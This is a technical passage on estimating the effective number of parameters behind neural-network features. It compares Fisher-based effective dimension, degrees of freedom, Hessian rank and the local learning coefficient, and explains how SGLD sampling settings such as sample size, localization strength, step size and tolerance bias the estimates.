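Another family of estimates derives the cutoff from the number of observations. These estimates use the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly small weight changes affect a model's predicted probabilities. Like the Hessian of the functional loss, it is an average of products of gradients, here those of log probabilities.

Berezniuk, Figalli and colleagues (2020), in *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension*, start from the fact that n observations determine a parameter only to within about 1/√n. They cover the space of possible models with cubes of that size, using the Fisher matrix to measure distances. A line needs about √n cubes and a square about n, so the number of cubes reveals the dimension at that resolution. If the Fisher matrix is the same everywhere, the effective dimension is

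Σ log(1 + κλ) / log κ, with κ = n/2π

where the λ are its eigenvalues, rescaled so that their average is one. Roughly speaking, only eigenvalues above 2π/n count. In simulations of small networks, the result stayed well below the number of weights unless n was very large.

*Effective dimension of machine learning models* (Abbas, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) adapted the definition to a trained network by averaging over a small ball around its weights instead of over all possible settings. It also replaced κ with γn/(2π log n), where γ is a constant. As n grows, the effective dimension approaches the rank of the Fisher matrix, though sometimes very slowly. For a network with about 100,000 weights trained to recognize handwritten digits, it was 23,474 at n = 500,000 and 33,933 at n = 10 million. The training set had only 60,000 images, so n was a setting in the formula, not the amount of data.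 Raising n lowered the cutoff on the rescaled eigenvalues from about 0.055 to 0.0034 and shrank the ball.

A Fisher matrix requires a probability distribution, but a feature has only one value on each input. Adding random noise of a fixed size is one way to give the feature a distribution. *A two-scale Complexity Measure for Deep Learning Models* (Datres, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) does this for each layer of a network. If the noise is normally distributed, the feature's Fisher matrix is again its Gram matrix of gradients, up to a constant. The rescaling removes the constant, so lengthening the direction v does not change the result, which is an advantage over the soft count at a fixed α.

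The rescaling also makes the estimate depend on how many weights have no effect on the feature, because those weights lower the average eigenvalue. With n = 1,000, the formula gives 2.09 for the three-weight feature on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding 97 upstream weights that don't affect the feature raises the estimate to 3.47, although the rank is still two. A feature in GPT-2 small has at most 6,816 nonzero eigenvalues on the data described above and tens of millions of zero eigenvalues, so the distortion could be large. It disappears only as log n becomes large.

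### Degrees of freedom

Statisticians also measure a model's complexity by how much its fitted values respond to changes in the data. Suppose we change one training label, refit the model and record how far the prediction for that example moves per unit change in the label. The sum of these sensitivities over all examples is the model's degrees of freedom. If the model predicts the average of n numbers, raising one number by 1 raises its prediction by 1/n, so the sum is one. In ordinary linear regression, the sum equals the number of parameters.

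In *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks*, Gao and Jojic (2016) estimated a network's degrees of freedom by adding small random changes to the labels and retraining the network. On some real datasets, networks had several orders of magnitude more weights than degrees of freedom. Among networks with the same number of weights, deeper ones had fewer degrees of freedom.

Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, studied small networks that predict yes-or-no outcomes. They flipped about a tenth of the labels at a time, refitted the network, and repeated this until they had flipped every label many times. They compared the resulting estimate of effective degrees of freedom with one from cross-validation, which measures how much worse a model predicts data it wasn't trained on.

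A network with 41 weights had 3.7 degrees of freedom when the outcomes were random and the inputs were two yes-or-no variables. Two such variables have only four combinations, so the network can fit at most four separate values. With eight continuous inputs and 200 random outcomes, a network with 101 weights had 178 degrees of freedom, and cross-validation gave an estimate of 404. A count of sensitivities can exceed the number of weights because refitting a nonlinear network can lead to a very different solution.

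The two methods agreed mainly when the model suited the data. In a dataset of 189 births, they gave 6.1 and 5.6 for a well-chosen model that predicted low birth weight from three variables, but 125 and 270 for a larger network that used all eight. Zhou and Landsittel conclude that degrees of freedom are the more stable measure, since they do not require the model to describe the data well.

This idea does not carry over directly to a latent feature, because training never gave the feature target labels that could be flipped. One could treat the feature's current values as labels, alter them slightly and retrain the upstream weights to match, but the result would depend on the retraining method as well as the network. If the feature responds linearly to small weight changes and the retraining includes a penalty of ½α‖Δ‖², the degrees of freedom equal exactly Σ h/(h + α), so the soft count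 gives the same answer without retraining.

### Directions that rank misses

Moving along a direction with zero curvature can still change a feature. Suppose that a·b·x is one of several paths that contribute to the feature, and that the weights a and b are both zero. The path's gradient is (bx, ax), which is zero on every input, so neither weight adds to the rank. Changing either weight alone has no effect, but if both rise to 0.1, the feature changes by 0.01x and the functional loss becomes 0.0001 times the average of x². The loss along this diagonal grows as the fourth power of the change, so the Hessian, which contains only second derivatives, does not capture it. Such paths may be common, because weight decay tends to push both weights of an unused path toward zero.

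Rank can also overcount when small changes in loss don't matter. Bushnaq and colleagues consider a single weight w with the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. At c = 0.01 the curvature at zero is tiny but positive, so the rank counts w as one full parameter. But the quartic term is larger once w exceeds 0.01, where the loss is only 0.00000002. If the tolerated loss is well above that, the quadratic term has almost no influence on how far w can move. A soft count with α = 0.01 gives w a value of only 0.02, which is too low because the quartic term still restricts it. A quartic direction is constrained less than an ordinary one but more than a free one. Giving it a value in between requires a measure such as the local learning coefficient, which depends on the volume of acceptable weight settings instead of the curvature at one point.

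## Counting by the volume of equivalent weight settings

The learning coefficient measures how quickly the volume of acceptable weight settings shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter. Each constrained direction makes the volume shrink faster, while free directions have no effect. A direction along which the loss grows as the fourth power counts half as much as one along which it grows quadratically.

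### How fast the volume shrinks

For a tolerance ε, V(ε) is the volume of the set of weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is below ε. This volume is a length if there is one weight, an area if there are two, and so on. For the functional loss, the set contains every nearby setting of the upstream weights that changes the feature by a root-mean-square amount less than √ε.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC, λ, as the exponent in the law

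V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ as ε → 0

where c is a constant. Multiplying a small tolerance by 16 therefore multiplies the volume by 16^λ. The law comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which different parameters give the same predictions. For some losses the volume also contains a power of log(1/ε), which changes much more slowly than ε^λ.

A simple example is the loss w₁² + w₂². The weight settings with a loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε, so λ = 1. With N such weights, the disc becomes an N-dimensional ball of radius √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(N/2), so λ = N/2. Adding a weight with no effect on the loss multiplies the volume by the range of that weight, which doesn't depend on ε, so λ stays the same.

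Weights can also be free to vary along a curve. For the feature a·b·x, whose loss is proportional to (ab − 6)², the acceptable settings form a thin strip around the curve ab = 6. As ε shrinks, the strip's width shrinks in proportion to √ε while its length hardly changes, so its area scales as √ε and λ = 1/2.

Lau and colleagues' other example is w₁²w₂⁴, with both weights at zero. All the second derivatives are zero there, so the Hessian has rank zero, yet changing both weights together raises the loss. Suppose that each weight can range from −1 to 1. The loss is below ε when |w₁|·w₂² is below √ε. If |w₂| is less than ε^(1/4), any value of w₁ will do, which gives an area of 4ε^(1/4). For larger |w₂|, |w₁| must be below √ε/w₂², which adds 4ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The total is

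V(ε) = 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2)

The first term dominates when ε is small, so λ = 1/4.

According to *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, if a loss is a product of even powers of different weights, λ is one divided by the largest power. For a sum of losses that involve separate weights, their λ values add. The loss w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ therefore has λ = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, twice the value for w₁²w₂⁴, although the Hessian is zero in both cases.

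### Twice the exponent

N ordinary directions give λ = N/2, so Bushnaq and colleagues define the effective parameter count as 2λ. The table compares this count with the Hessian rank.

| Loss | Trained weights | Hessian rank | λ | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (ab − 6)² | (2, 3) | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| a²b² | (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
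| w₁²w₂⁴ | (0, 0) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The third row is the unused path a·b·x, which is not counted by the rank. Measured by volume, it has one effective parameter, the same as when the path is in use.

λ is at least half the rank of the Hessian and at most half the number of weights. The lower bound holds because, if the rank is r, a smooth change of coordinates turns the loss into a sum of r squares plus a function of the remaining coordinates. The squares contribute r/2 to λ, and the remaining function contributes zero or more.

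The Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between models, penalizes a model in proportion to its number of parameters. Watanabe showed that the doubled exponent, 2λ, should replace that number when the model has free directions.

Unlike the soft count, λ doesn't depend on how the network scales its weights. For a·b·x, λ is 1/2 at a = 2, b = 3 and also at a = 1, b = 6. Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, invertible change of variables leaves λ unchanged.

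### The count in bits

Picking out one of 64 equal regions takes six bits, because 2⁶ = 64. Similarly, picking out the acceptable settings from a surrounding region of volume V₀ takes log₂(V₀/V(ε)) bits. Halving a small ε divides V(ε) by 2^λ, so Lau and colleagues describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

The error ε here is the loss, which for a feature is the squared change in its value. Halving the typical change therefore means dividing ε by four, which takes 2λ more bits, or one for each effective parameter. In the same way, one more binary digit halves the rounding error in an ordinary number.

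In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove a related result about sending data. The sender first transmits a weight setting to limited precision, then transmits n observations in a code based on the resulting model. A rougher weight setting is shorter to send, but it fits the data less well, so the encoded observations are longer. The best tolerance is proportional to 1/n. If the model can represent the true distribution exactly, there is a code whose total length exceeds the ideal by about λ log n.

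They also tested whether the LLC predicts how far one can compress a real model. They rounded the weights of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to fewer and fewer levels until the loss had risen by 0.5, and repeated this at many points in training. Over much of training, the number of bits each model needed rose linearly with its estimated LLC, with an R² of 0.98. Both quantities rise during training, so a close fit is less surprising than it would be across unrelated models. The test used the LLC for the whole model's training loss, so it supports interpreting the LLC as a number of bits but doesn't check that interpretation for a single feature.

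### Why the tolerance should not go to zero

Singular learning theory takes the limit of zero tolerance because it deals with learning from unlimited data. A Bayesian learner that has seen n examples gives each weight setting a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nL), where L is the loss. Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n are very unlikely, so as n grows only exact equivalence matters.

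Real training stops after a finite number of steps on finite data. Bushnaq and colleagues think of the resulting network as a core algorithm plus noise that isn't worth explaining. In the limit of zero tolerance, 2λ includes every weight change that alters the noise.

The limit could also make the count useless for comparing features. If the 6,816 gradients in the GPT-2 experiment are linearly independent, the loss is a sum of 6,816 squares in suitable coordinates, so λ is exactly 3,408 for both learned features and random directions.

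Bushnaq and colleagues therefore stop at a nonzero tolerance and define

λ(ε) = ε · d/dε log V(ε)

which is the slope at ε of a graph of log V against log ε. The effective parameter count at that tolerance is 2λ(ε). If V(ε) were exactly c·ε^λ, the slope would be λ at every tolerance.

In the earlier example, where the loss is c²w² + w⁴ and c is small, the two terms are equal at w = ±c, where the loss is 2c⁴. When ε is well above c⁴, the quartic term limits w to between about −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so V(ε) ≈ 2ε^(1/4) and the count is 1/2. When ε is well below c⁴, the quadratic term limits w to between about −√ε/c and √ε/c, so V(ε) ≈ 2√ε/c and the count is 1. Bushnaq and colleagues put the crossover at c^(1/4), which must be a slip. For c = 0.01, c^(1/4) is about 0.3, while c⁴ is 0.00000001.

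The change is gradual. If the acceptable settings run from −w to w, differentiating gives a count of (c² + w²)/(c² + 2w²). With c = 0.01:

| Tolerance ε | Largest acceptable w | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.100 | 0.50 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.031 | 0.52 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.008 | 0.72 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.001 | 0.99 |

The count can approach its limit slowly, as it does for an unused path. If the path's two weights, a and b, each range from −1 to 1, the area where the loss a²b² is at most ε is 4√ε·(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). The effective count is 0.70 at ε = 0.01 and 0.87 at ε = 0.000001, and it reaches 1 only in the limit as ε goes to 0. A network with many unused paths could therefore have a count noticeably below its limit at any practical tolerance.

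A nonzero tolerance removes a weakly constrained direction from the count only if something also limits how far the weights can move. If the loss is w₁² + 0.000001·w₂² and w₂ can take any value, the acceptable settings form a long ellipse whose area is proportional to ε, so the count is two at every tolerance. If both weights must stay between −1 and 1, then at ε = 0.0001 every allowed value of w₂ is acceptable and the count is about one.

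Bushnaq and colleagues' treatment of small activations needs a similar limit. They estimate that if a layer's activations are smaller than √ε along some direction, the count falls by one for each neuron in the next layer. A weight that multiplies an activation of typical size s can change by about √ε/s before the loss reaches ε. If s is below √ε, the weight can change by more than one, but this makes it effectively free only if weights in the network usually vary by no more than one. The choice of which weights count as "near" the trained ones does not affect λ as the tolerance goes to zero, but at a nonzero tolerance the result depends on both this choice and the tolerance.

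### Choosing a tolerance

Nobody has a general method for choosing ε. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest basing the choice on the research question. For example, one could train several networks on the same task from different random seeds and set ε to roughly the variance between them, since smaller differences presumably don't matter to the task.

This works for a network's outputs, because one can directly compare the outputs of two networks trained on the same task. It is harder for a latent feature, which has no predefined counterpart in another network. One would first have to match features between the networks, and a bad match would look like a large amount of noise. Features also differ in variance, so a tolerance equal to 1% of one feature's variance may be half of another's. The ranking of two features could therefore depend on whether the comparison uses the same ε for both or the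 same fraction of each feature's variance.

*Dmitry's Koan* argues that interpretability researchers often ignore the question of precision, and proposes a "natural scale" to help them keep track of it.

Estimates of the LLC usually involve a tolerance, even when nobody has chosen one. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, break the statistics of text into patterns, from strong to weak, and prove that under certain conditions the weakest ones barely affect a sampling-based estimate. The inverse temperature, which sets how strongly the sampler avoids weights with a higher loss, determines which patterns affect the estimate. Raising it makes the estimate sensitive to weaker patterns, such as rarer pairs of tokens.

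The proof requires that the curvature of the loss not exceed a limit, which is 30 at the settings used for Pythia-6.9B. Chen and Murfet could find no curvature measurements for large transformers, but they cite an image network with only 270,000 weights whose largest curvature was about 150. The guarantee may therefore not apply to the estimates people make in practice.

### Would a description need exactly that many parameters?

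In this notation, Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that a description with no redundancy, accurate up to noise of size ε, needs exactly 2λ(ε) parameters. They give a partial argument for fully connected ReLU networks, showing how to choose new coordinates for each layer so that free directions from linearly dependent activations and from neurons that fire together become missing connections. Each such free direction, apart from the rescaling that every ReLU neuron has, gives at least one pair of variables in neighboring layers that don't interact, so a description can leave out the connection between them. They assume that the linear dependence and the synchronization are exact, which they aren't in real networks.

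The conjecture can't be true in every case, because the count can be a fraction. Suppose a feature is w²·x and the trained weight is w = 0. The loss is proportional to w⁴, so the effective count is 1/2, but a description still needs one number, the coefficient of x. If the network stored that coefficient directly as u = w², the loss would be proportional to u² and the count would be one. Lau and colleagues' proof that λ stays the same doesn't apply to this change of variables, because w and −w give the same u. The mismatch may be small for networks where most constrained directions are quadratic, but nobody knows how common fractional directions are in large models.

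### Measuring the volume itself

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate V(ε) itself at a fixed tolerance, rather than its exponent. They use a behavioral loss, the KL divergence from the trained network's outputs. They replace ordinary volume with the probability that the network's random initialization would produce a setting in the acceptable region, because ordinary volume can be infinite when some weights have no effect. In a network that reads handwritten digits, for example, some pixels are never used in the test images, so the weights on them can take any value.

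The method starts at the trained weights, picks a random direction and searches for the distance r at which the loss reaches the tolerance. A ball of radius r in n dimensions has a volume proportional to rⁿ, so averaging rⁿ over many random directions estimates the ordinary volume. In the version based on initialization, each distance is weighted by its probability. The total includes only settings that a straight line from the trained weights can reach without leaving the acceptable region.

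With millions of weights, estimating the volume by sampling random directions nearly always gives far too small a result. Suppose the acceptable region is an ellipsoid with 1,000 axes, half with radius 1 and half with radius 100. Its volume equals that of a ball of radius 10. But a random direction has components along all the axes, and the short axes cause it to reach the boundary at a distance of about 1.4. The estimate is then too small by a factor of about 7¹⁰⁰⁰, or 850 orders of magnitude. The average would be right with enough samples, but the rare directions that account for most of the volume would almost never be sampled.

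Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. For large networks, they find these directions using the record of past squared gradients that Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps for each weight. The method hardly ever overestimates noticeably, so larger estimates are better. In a small network with 4,810 weights, using the diagonal of the Hessian to guide sampling helped a great deal, but using the full Hessian barely helped. They found this surprising and could not fully explain it.

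For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimated chance that random initialization would land within a KL divergence of 0.01 of the trained model is one in 10 to the power of 360 million. This is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per weight, more than the 32 bits of a standard floating-point number. The excess may come partly from underestimating the volume and partly from trained weights that lie far from their usual starting values.

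The volume fell as Pythia trained, as one would expect if the model was storing more information. Scherlis and Belrose also compared two copies of an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, one of which they had trained to fit its training data but do badly on a separate set of images. By the end of training, this copy generalized worse than the other and had a smaller volume, even when they measured the volume on images outside that set.

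These results are about information, and the number of bits doesn't determine the number of effective parameters. The number of bits comes from the logarithm of V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ, so it depends on c as well as λ, and c depends on how steep the loss is. Suppose each weight ranges from −1 to 1 and the tolerance is 0.01. The loss w₁² + w₂² has two effective parameters, and its acceptable settings take up 1/127 of the square, which is about 7 bits. The loss 1,000,000·w² has one effective parameter, but its acceptable settings take up 1/10,000 of the interval, which is about 13 bits. Ranking features by volume can therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by effective parameters.

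The volume also depends on how a network's weights are scaled. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that multiplying one layer's weights by a factor and dividing the next layer's by the same factor leaves the network's function unchanged but may change the estimated volume. It still describes the method as useful, because the volumes of different solutions can differ by much more than the errors.

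In principle, one could recover the exponent by measuring the volume at several tolerances. Scherlis and Belrose did this for Pythia 31M and found a slope of about n/2, where n is the number of weights. Taken literally, this slope would mean the model has no free directions, but every attention head has some. They suggest the cause may be that they used KL divergence instead of the training loss, or that they used the initialization distribution, which limits how much flat directions contribute.

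The sampling method could produce the same slope by itself. Suppose the loss is w₁², w₂ is free, and both weights lie between −1 and 1. The area where the loss is at most ε is about 4√ε, so the true count is one. Along a random line from the center, the loss reaches ε at a distance proportional to √ε unless the line is almost exactly parallel to the w₂ axis. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the chance that any of 100 random lines stays within the tolerance all the way to the edge is less than 1%. The estimated area is then proportional to ε, which gives a count of two. Whenever the loss is quadratic along every sampled line, the estimated volume for a network with n weights is proportional to ε^(n/2), however many free directions the network has.

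## How sampling produces an estimate, and what sample size and settings do to it

Sampling along straight lines badly underestimates the volume of acceptable weight settings. Researchers usually estimate the LLC by moving through the acceptable region in many small steps instead. The average loss along the path gives the exponent λ, but not the volume.

### From sampled losses to a count

Lau and colleagues sample weight settings w with probability proportional to

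exp( −nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² )

where L is the loss, w* the trained weights, n the sample size and β the inverse temperature. The term with γ keeps the samples near w*. Their estimate of the LLC is

λ̂ = nβ · ( average of L(w) over the samples − L(w*) )

The functional loss is zero at w*, so a feature's λ̂ is nβ times the average loss. The estimated effective parameter count is 2λ̂.

The formula follows from the volume law. If we ignore γ for now and assume V(ε) = c·ε^λ, the volume with a loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1), and the sampler weights it in proportion to exp(−nβε). The sampled losses therefore follow a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying that mean by nβ gives λ.

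The tolerance behind an estimate is roughly λ/(nβ), because most samples have a loss near that value. With λ = 50 and nβ = 1,000, the typical loss is 0.05. A larger nβ makes the tolerance stricter. At the same settings, a feature with a higher count has a looser tolerance than one with a lower count.

Lau and colleagues follow Watanabe in setting β to 1/log n. Real training data contain noise, and at β = 1 the sampler would fit some of it, which distorts the estimate. A smaller β lets the loss rise further above its minimum, so the noise matters less. A feature's functional loss contains no such noise, because its targets are the network's own values. For a fixed set of inputs, n and β enter the calculation only as the product nβ, which sets the tolerance. There is therefore no special reason to use β = 1/log n for a feature.

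### The sampling loop

The standard sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. It resembles ordinary training with added noise. For one feature, it works like this:

1. Store the feature's values on all the inputs at the trained weights, and start with w = w*.
2. Draw a minibatch of m inputs, compute the feature with the current weights, and record the mean squared difference from the stored values.
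3. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the upstream weights.
4. Change the weights by −(η/2)·(nβ·gradient + γ(w − w*)), where η is the step size. Then add to each weight a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance η.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, discard the early losses, average the rest and multiply by nβ.

The gradient is zero at w*, so at first only the noise moves the weights. The gradient soon pushes them back along constrained directions, but only the γ term does so along free directions. Each step takes about as much compute as a training step, so running the sampler separately for every feature takes a lot of compute.

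Lau and colleagues set n to the number of examples in the dataset, but an example can be defined in more than one way. In the GPT-2 experiment, n could be 213 if each sequence counts as an example, or 6,816 if each token does. With β = 1/log n, nβ would be about 40 or about 770.

A software default can set the tolerance without the user noticing. The *devinterp.optim package* from Timaeus, where two of Lau's coauthors work, includes an SGLD sampler. By default, its sampling routine sets nβ to m/log m, where m is the batch size, not the dataset size. That gives about 9 for batches of 32 and 82 for batches of 512. People usually choose the batch size to suit their hardware, but with this default, changing it would also change the tolerance.

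Lau and colleagues recommend a localization strength γ between 1 and 10 when the sampler is unstable, although they used γ = 100 for a small language model and for a network that classifies handwritten digits. If γ is too large, the pull toward w* outweighs the loss, and the samples no longer reflect the loss's shape.

The remaining settings control how accurately the loop samples from the intended distribution. Smaller batches take less compute but make the gradients noisier. Burn-in is the early part of the run, before the loss has leveled off, and including it would lower the estimate. For deep linear networks (networks of matrix multiplications with no nonlinearity), Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of each run. Running several chains (complete runs) with different random numbers shows how much the estimate varies by chance. Lau and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 draws each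 for their language model.

### Deriving the estimate for a quadratic loss

If the loss is quadratic and the sampling is exact, we can derive what the estimate will be. Use coordinates along the Hessian's principal directions, so that L = ½ Σ hδ², where δ is the displacement along a direction with curvature h. The probability of a weight setting is then proportional to a product of factors

exp( −½(nβh + γ)δ² )

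with one factor for each direction. Each δ therefore has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/(nβh + γ), and its direction contributes ½h/(nβh + γ) to the average loss. Adding up the directions, multiplying by nβ and doubling gives

2λ̂ = Σ h / (h + γ/(nβ))

This is the soft count, with γ/(nβ) in place of α as the cutoff.

As an example, take a feature with 10 directions of curvature 10, 100 directions of curvature 0.01 and any number of free directions. Its exact count is 110. With β = 1/log n, the estimates are:

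| n | nβ | γ = 1 | γ = 100 | γ = 1, feature multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 | 28 | 7 | 106 |
| 1,000 | 145 | 69 | 11 | 109 |
| 10,000 | 1,086 | 102 | 20 | 110 |
| 100,000 | 8,686 | 109 | 56 | 110 |

With γ = 1, changing only n in the formula raises the estimate from 28 to 109. The feature, the network and the inputs stay the same, whereas adding real inputs could also change the curvatures. With γ = 100, the estimate at n = 100 misses even some of the 10 steep directions.

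The settings can also change which feature has the higher estimate. At n = 100 and γ = 1, a second feature with 60 directions of curvature 1 would have an estimate of 57, compared with 28 for the first feature. At n = 1,000, the second feature's estimate would be 60 and the first's would be 69.

Setting γ to zero, the Timaeus sampler's default, removes the cutoff from the formula, which then gives 110 at every n. In a sampling run, however, the length of the run becomes the cutoff, because weakly constrained directions take a very long time to spread out fully. Nothing limits movement along the free directions either, so the weights drift further the longer the sampler runs. In a real network, they eventually reach places where the loss has a different shape.

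### Features of different scale

Multiplying a feature by 10 multiplies its functional loss, and therefore every curvature, by 100. In the table, this raises the estimate at n = 100 from 28 to 106, even though the larger feature depends on the same weights in the same way and has the same true λ. In the quadratic formula, this has the same effect as multiplying nβ by 100 or dividing γ by 100.

A comparison at fixed settings therefore reflects both the number of directions and the size of the feature. If one group of features has a higher variance than another, it can get higher estimates for that reason alone, even when every direction v has length one.

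One remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation over the inputs, so that the same settings allow the same relative error in every feature. The original units make more sense if later layers respond to absolute changes in the activations, because an error of 0.1 may then matter equally in a large feature and a small one. When it is unclear which applies, it is best to use both the scaled and original units. If two groups differ only in the original units, the difference is probably in the size of the features.

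The soft count also depends on the scale of the weights. Lau and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem by rescaling two neighboring layers of a ReLU network without changing its function. Their estimates stayed the same as the scaling factor varied over eight orders of magnitude. But to make the test practical, they adjusted each layer's step size by hand to match its new scale, which would be hard in a network whose scales nobody set deliberately.

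### Step size and run length

The quadratic example also shows how the sampling loop can fail. At n = 100 and γ = 1, nβh + γ is about 218 along the steep directions and 1.2 along the shallow ones. Each step multiplies a displacement by 1 − (η/2)(nβh + γ) and adds noise of variance η. We can calculate the result exactly if every step uses all the inputs.

At η = 0.02, the multiplier for the steep directions is −1.18, so the displacements grow at every step and the sampler diverges. At η = 0.01, the multiplier is −0.09, which is stable, but the steps are too coarse for the steep directions and the estimate settles at about 40 instead of 28. At η = 0.001, the estimate settles at the right value, but slowly. The loss at step 200 corresponds to a count of 14, and the loss at step 2,000 to a count of 27.

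Lau and colleagues report the same pattern in practice. They found that step size was the most important setting. Large steps caused overestimates or numerical failure, while small steps caused underestimates. Larger models generally needed smaller steps, and so more of them. They used 10,000 steps of size 5 × 10⁻⁷ for deep linear networks with about a thousand weights, and 50,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁸ for networks with about 100 million weights.

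They recommend a diagnostic from a related algorithm, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which corrects numerical errors by rejecting some of its steps. SGLD never rejects a step, but one can still calculate the probability that MALA would have accepted it. Lau and colleagues aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower average calls for smaller steps, and a higher one allows larger steps that save time. (Their guide has these two directions the wrong way round, apparently by mistake.)

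### What the theory guarantees

The estimator is based on a theorem by Watanabe, which *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) restates for the local case. The theorem assumes exact sampling from a bounded region around w*, with β = β₀/log n for some constant β₀. Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, the bias of λ̂ goes to zero as n grows. If the model at w* also matches the true distribution of the data, the variance of λ̂ is at most about λβ₀/(2 log n).

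This variance shrinks very slowly as n grows. At β₀ = 1, the variance of the effective parameter count 2λ̂ is at most about 2λ/log n. For a true count of 100 and n = 100,000, that bound corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3. Halving this standard deviation would require quadrupling log n, which means increasing n to 10²⁰. These figures cover only the variation between datasets, and the sampler adds further variation.

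In practice, nobody meets the theorem's conditions, because a Gaussian pull toward w* replaces the bounded region. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the limit is still λ when γ satisfies suitable conditions. The quadratic formula is consistent with this conjecture, since for fixed γ the cutoff falls to zero as n grows. The Timaeus sampler also has an optional bounding box, which is closer to what the theorem requires.

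Using minibatches can also keep the samples from following the intended distribution. *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, by Brosse, Moulines and Durmus, proves that for losses with a single minimum and no free directions, SGLD's samples do not approach the intended distribution as n grows if the step size is the usual one, proportional to 1/n. They behave much like the path of ordinary training without the added noise.

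The cause is the noise in the minibatch gradients. Brosse and colleagues separate it into an additive part, present even at the best weights, and a multiplicative part, which grows with the distance from them. They studied a version of SGLD that subtracts the additive part and proved that its samples approach the intended distribution. In a simulated regression with up to 100,000 observations, the error of this version's average kept falling in proportion to 1/n, while the error for SGLD leveled off.

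For features, every input's functional loss has zero gradient at w*, so there is no additive part to subtract. The same is true of the behavioral loss but not of the training loss, where the gradients of individual examples cancel only on average. The proof does not cover losses with free directions, so it suggests, but does not guarantee, that minibatches do less harm here.

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested the effect of minibatches by comparing SGLD on batches of 32 with MALA on all the data, using a small ReLU network. The estimates agreed at every n from 100 to 100,000. The network itself had generated the targets, without noise, so this test had no additive part either, which makes it closer to the case of a feature than to ordinary training.

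The most serious gap in the theory concerns steep losses, because Langevin samplers with a fixed step size diverge if the gradient grows faster than linearly with distance. If the loss is w⁴, nβ is 1,000 and η is 0.001, each step subtracts 2w³ from w, ignoring the noise and the γ term. From w = 0.1 this moves the weight to 0.098, but from w = 1.1 it moves it to −1.56, then to about 6 and then to about −440. With a smaller step size, divergence starts at a larger weight, but the noise will still push the weight that far eventually.

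Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a deep linear network with M layers is a polynomial of degree 2M. With more than one layer, the gradient therefore grows too fast for the existing SGLD convergence proofs to apply. Even the two-layer network a·b·x has a loss of degree four. SGLD can still give good estimates for deep linear networks, probably because the runs stay near w* and end before they reach the region where the gradient grows too fast, but Hitchcock and Hoogland regard explaining this success as an open theoretical problem.

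### Taking the logarithm of the loss

In the GPT-2 experiment, the functional loss L often caused exploding gradients, so the researchers replaced it with log(1 + L). This divides the gradient by 1 + L, which makes it much smaller far from w*. Close to w*, where L is small, log(1 + L) is almost equal to L, so the two losses have the same λ in the limit of zero tolerance.

At a finite nβ, the replacement can change the estimate. Suppose again that the loss is quadratic, with N constrained directions, and that γ is zero. Sampling with L itself would give a count of exactly N. With log(1 + L), the probability of a weight setting is proportional to (1 + L)^(−nβ), and the count comes out at about

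−2nβ · ln( 1 − N/(2nβ) )

For N = 110, this is 110.4 at nβ = 8,686, almost no change, and 138 at nβ = 145. At nβ = 22 there is no valid distribution to sample from, because the new loss rises too slowly to keep the weights near w*, and they drift away. A positive γ stops the drift, but the estimate then depends mostly on γ.

The replacement is safe if the average loss during sampling is far below 1, because log(1 + L) and L are then nearly the same, and so are the estimates. The average is roughly λ/(nβ), so a feature with λ in the hundreds needs an nβ of many thousands. Multiplying a feature by 10 multiplies L by 100, which brings it closer to 1. Batch size can also affect the estimate if the code takes the logarithm of each minibatch's loss, because the average of these logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average loss.

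### Rare features and thresholds

The functional loss is an average over all inputs, so if only 1% of them activate a feature, the feature's curvatures are a hundredth of what they would be if every input activated it in the same way. For the feature in the table, this would lower the estimate at n = 1,000 and γ = 1 from 69 to 11, just as raising γ to 100 would. Rare features therefore tend to get low estimates unless they take large values when active.

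Estimates for rarely active features are also noisy. If a feature activates on 1% of tokens, a batch of 32 randomly chosen tokens has a 72% chance of containing none that activate it. The gradient and recorded loss for that batch are both zero, unless the changed weights have activated the feature on new tokens. The few batches with several active tokens contribute most of the average, so the sampler needs a longer run, larger batches or more chains.

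Choosing inputs that activate the feature more often would help with both problems. The estimate would then describe the feature on those chosen inputs. A fair comparison would need the same share of active inputs for every feature, including random directions.

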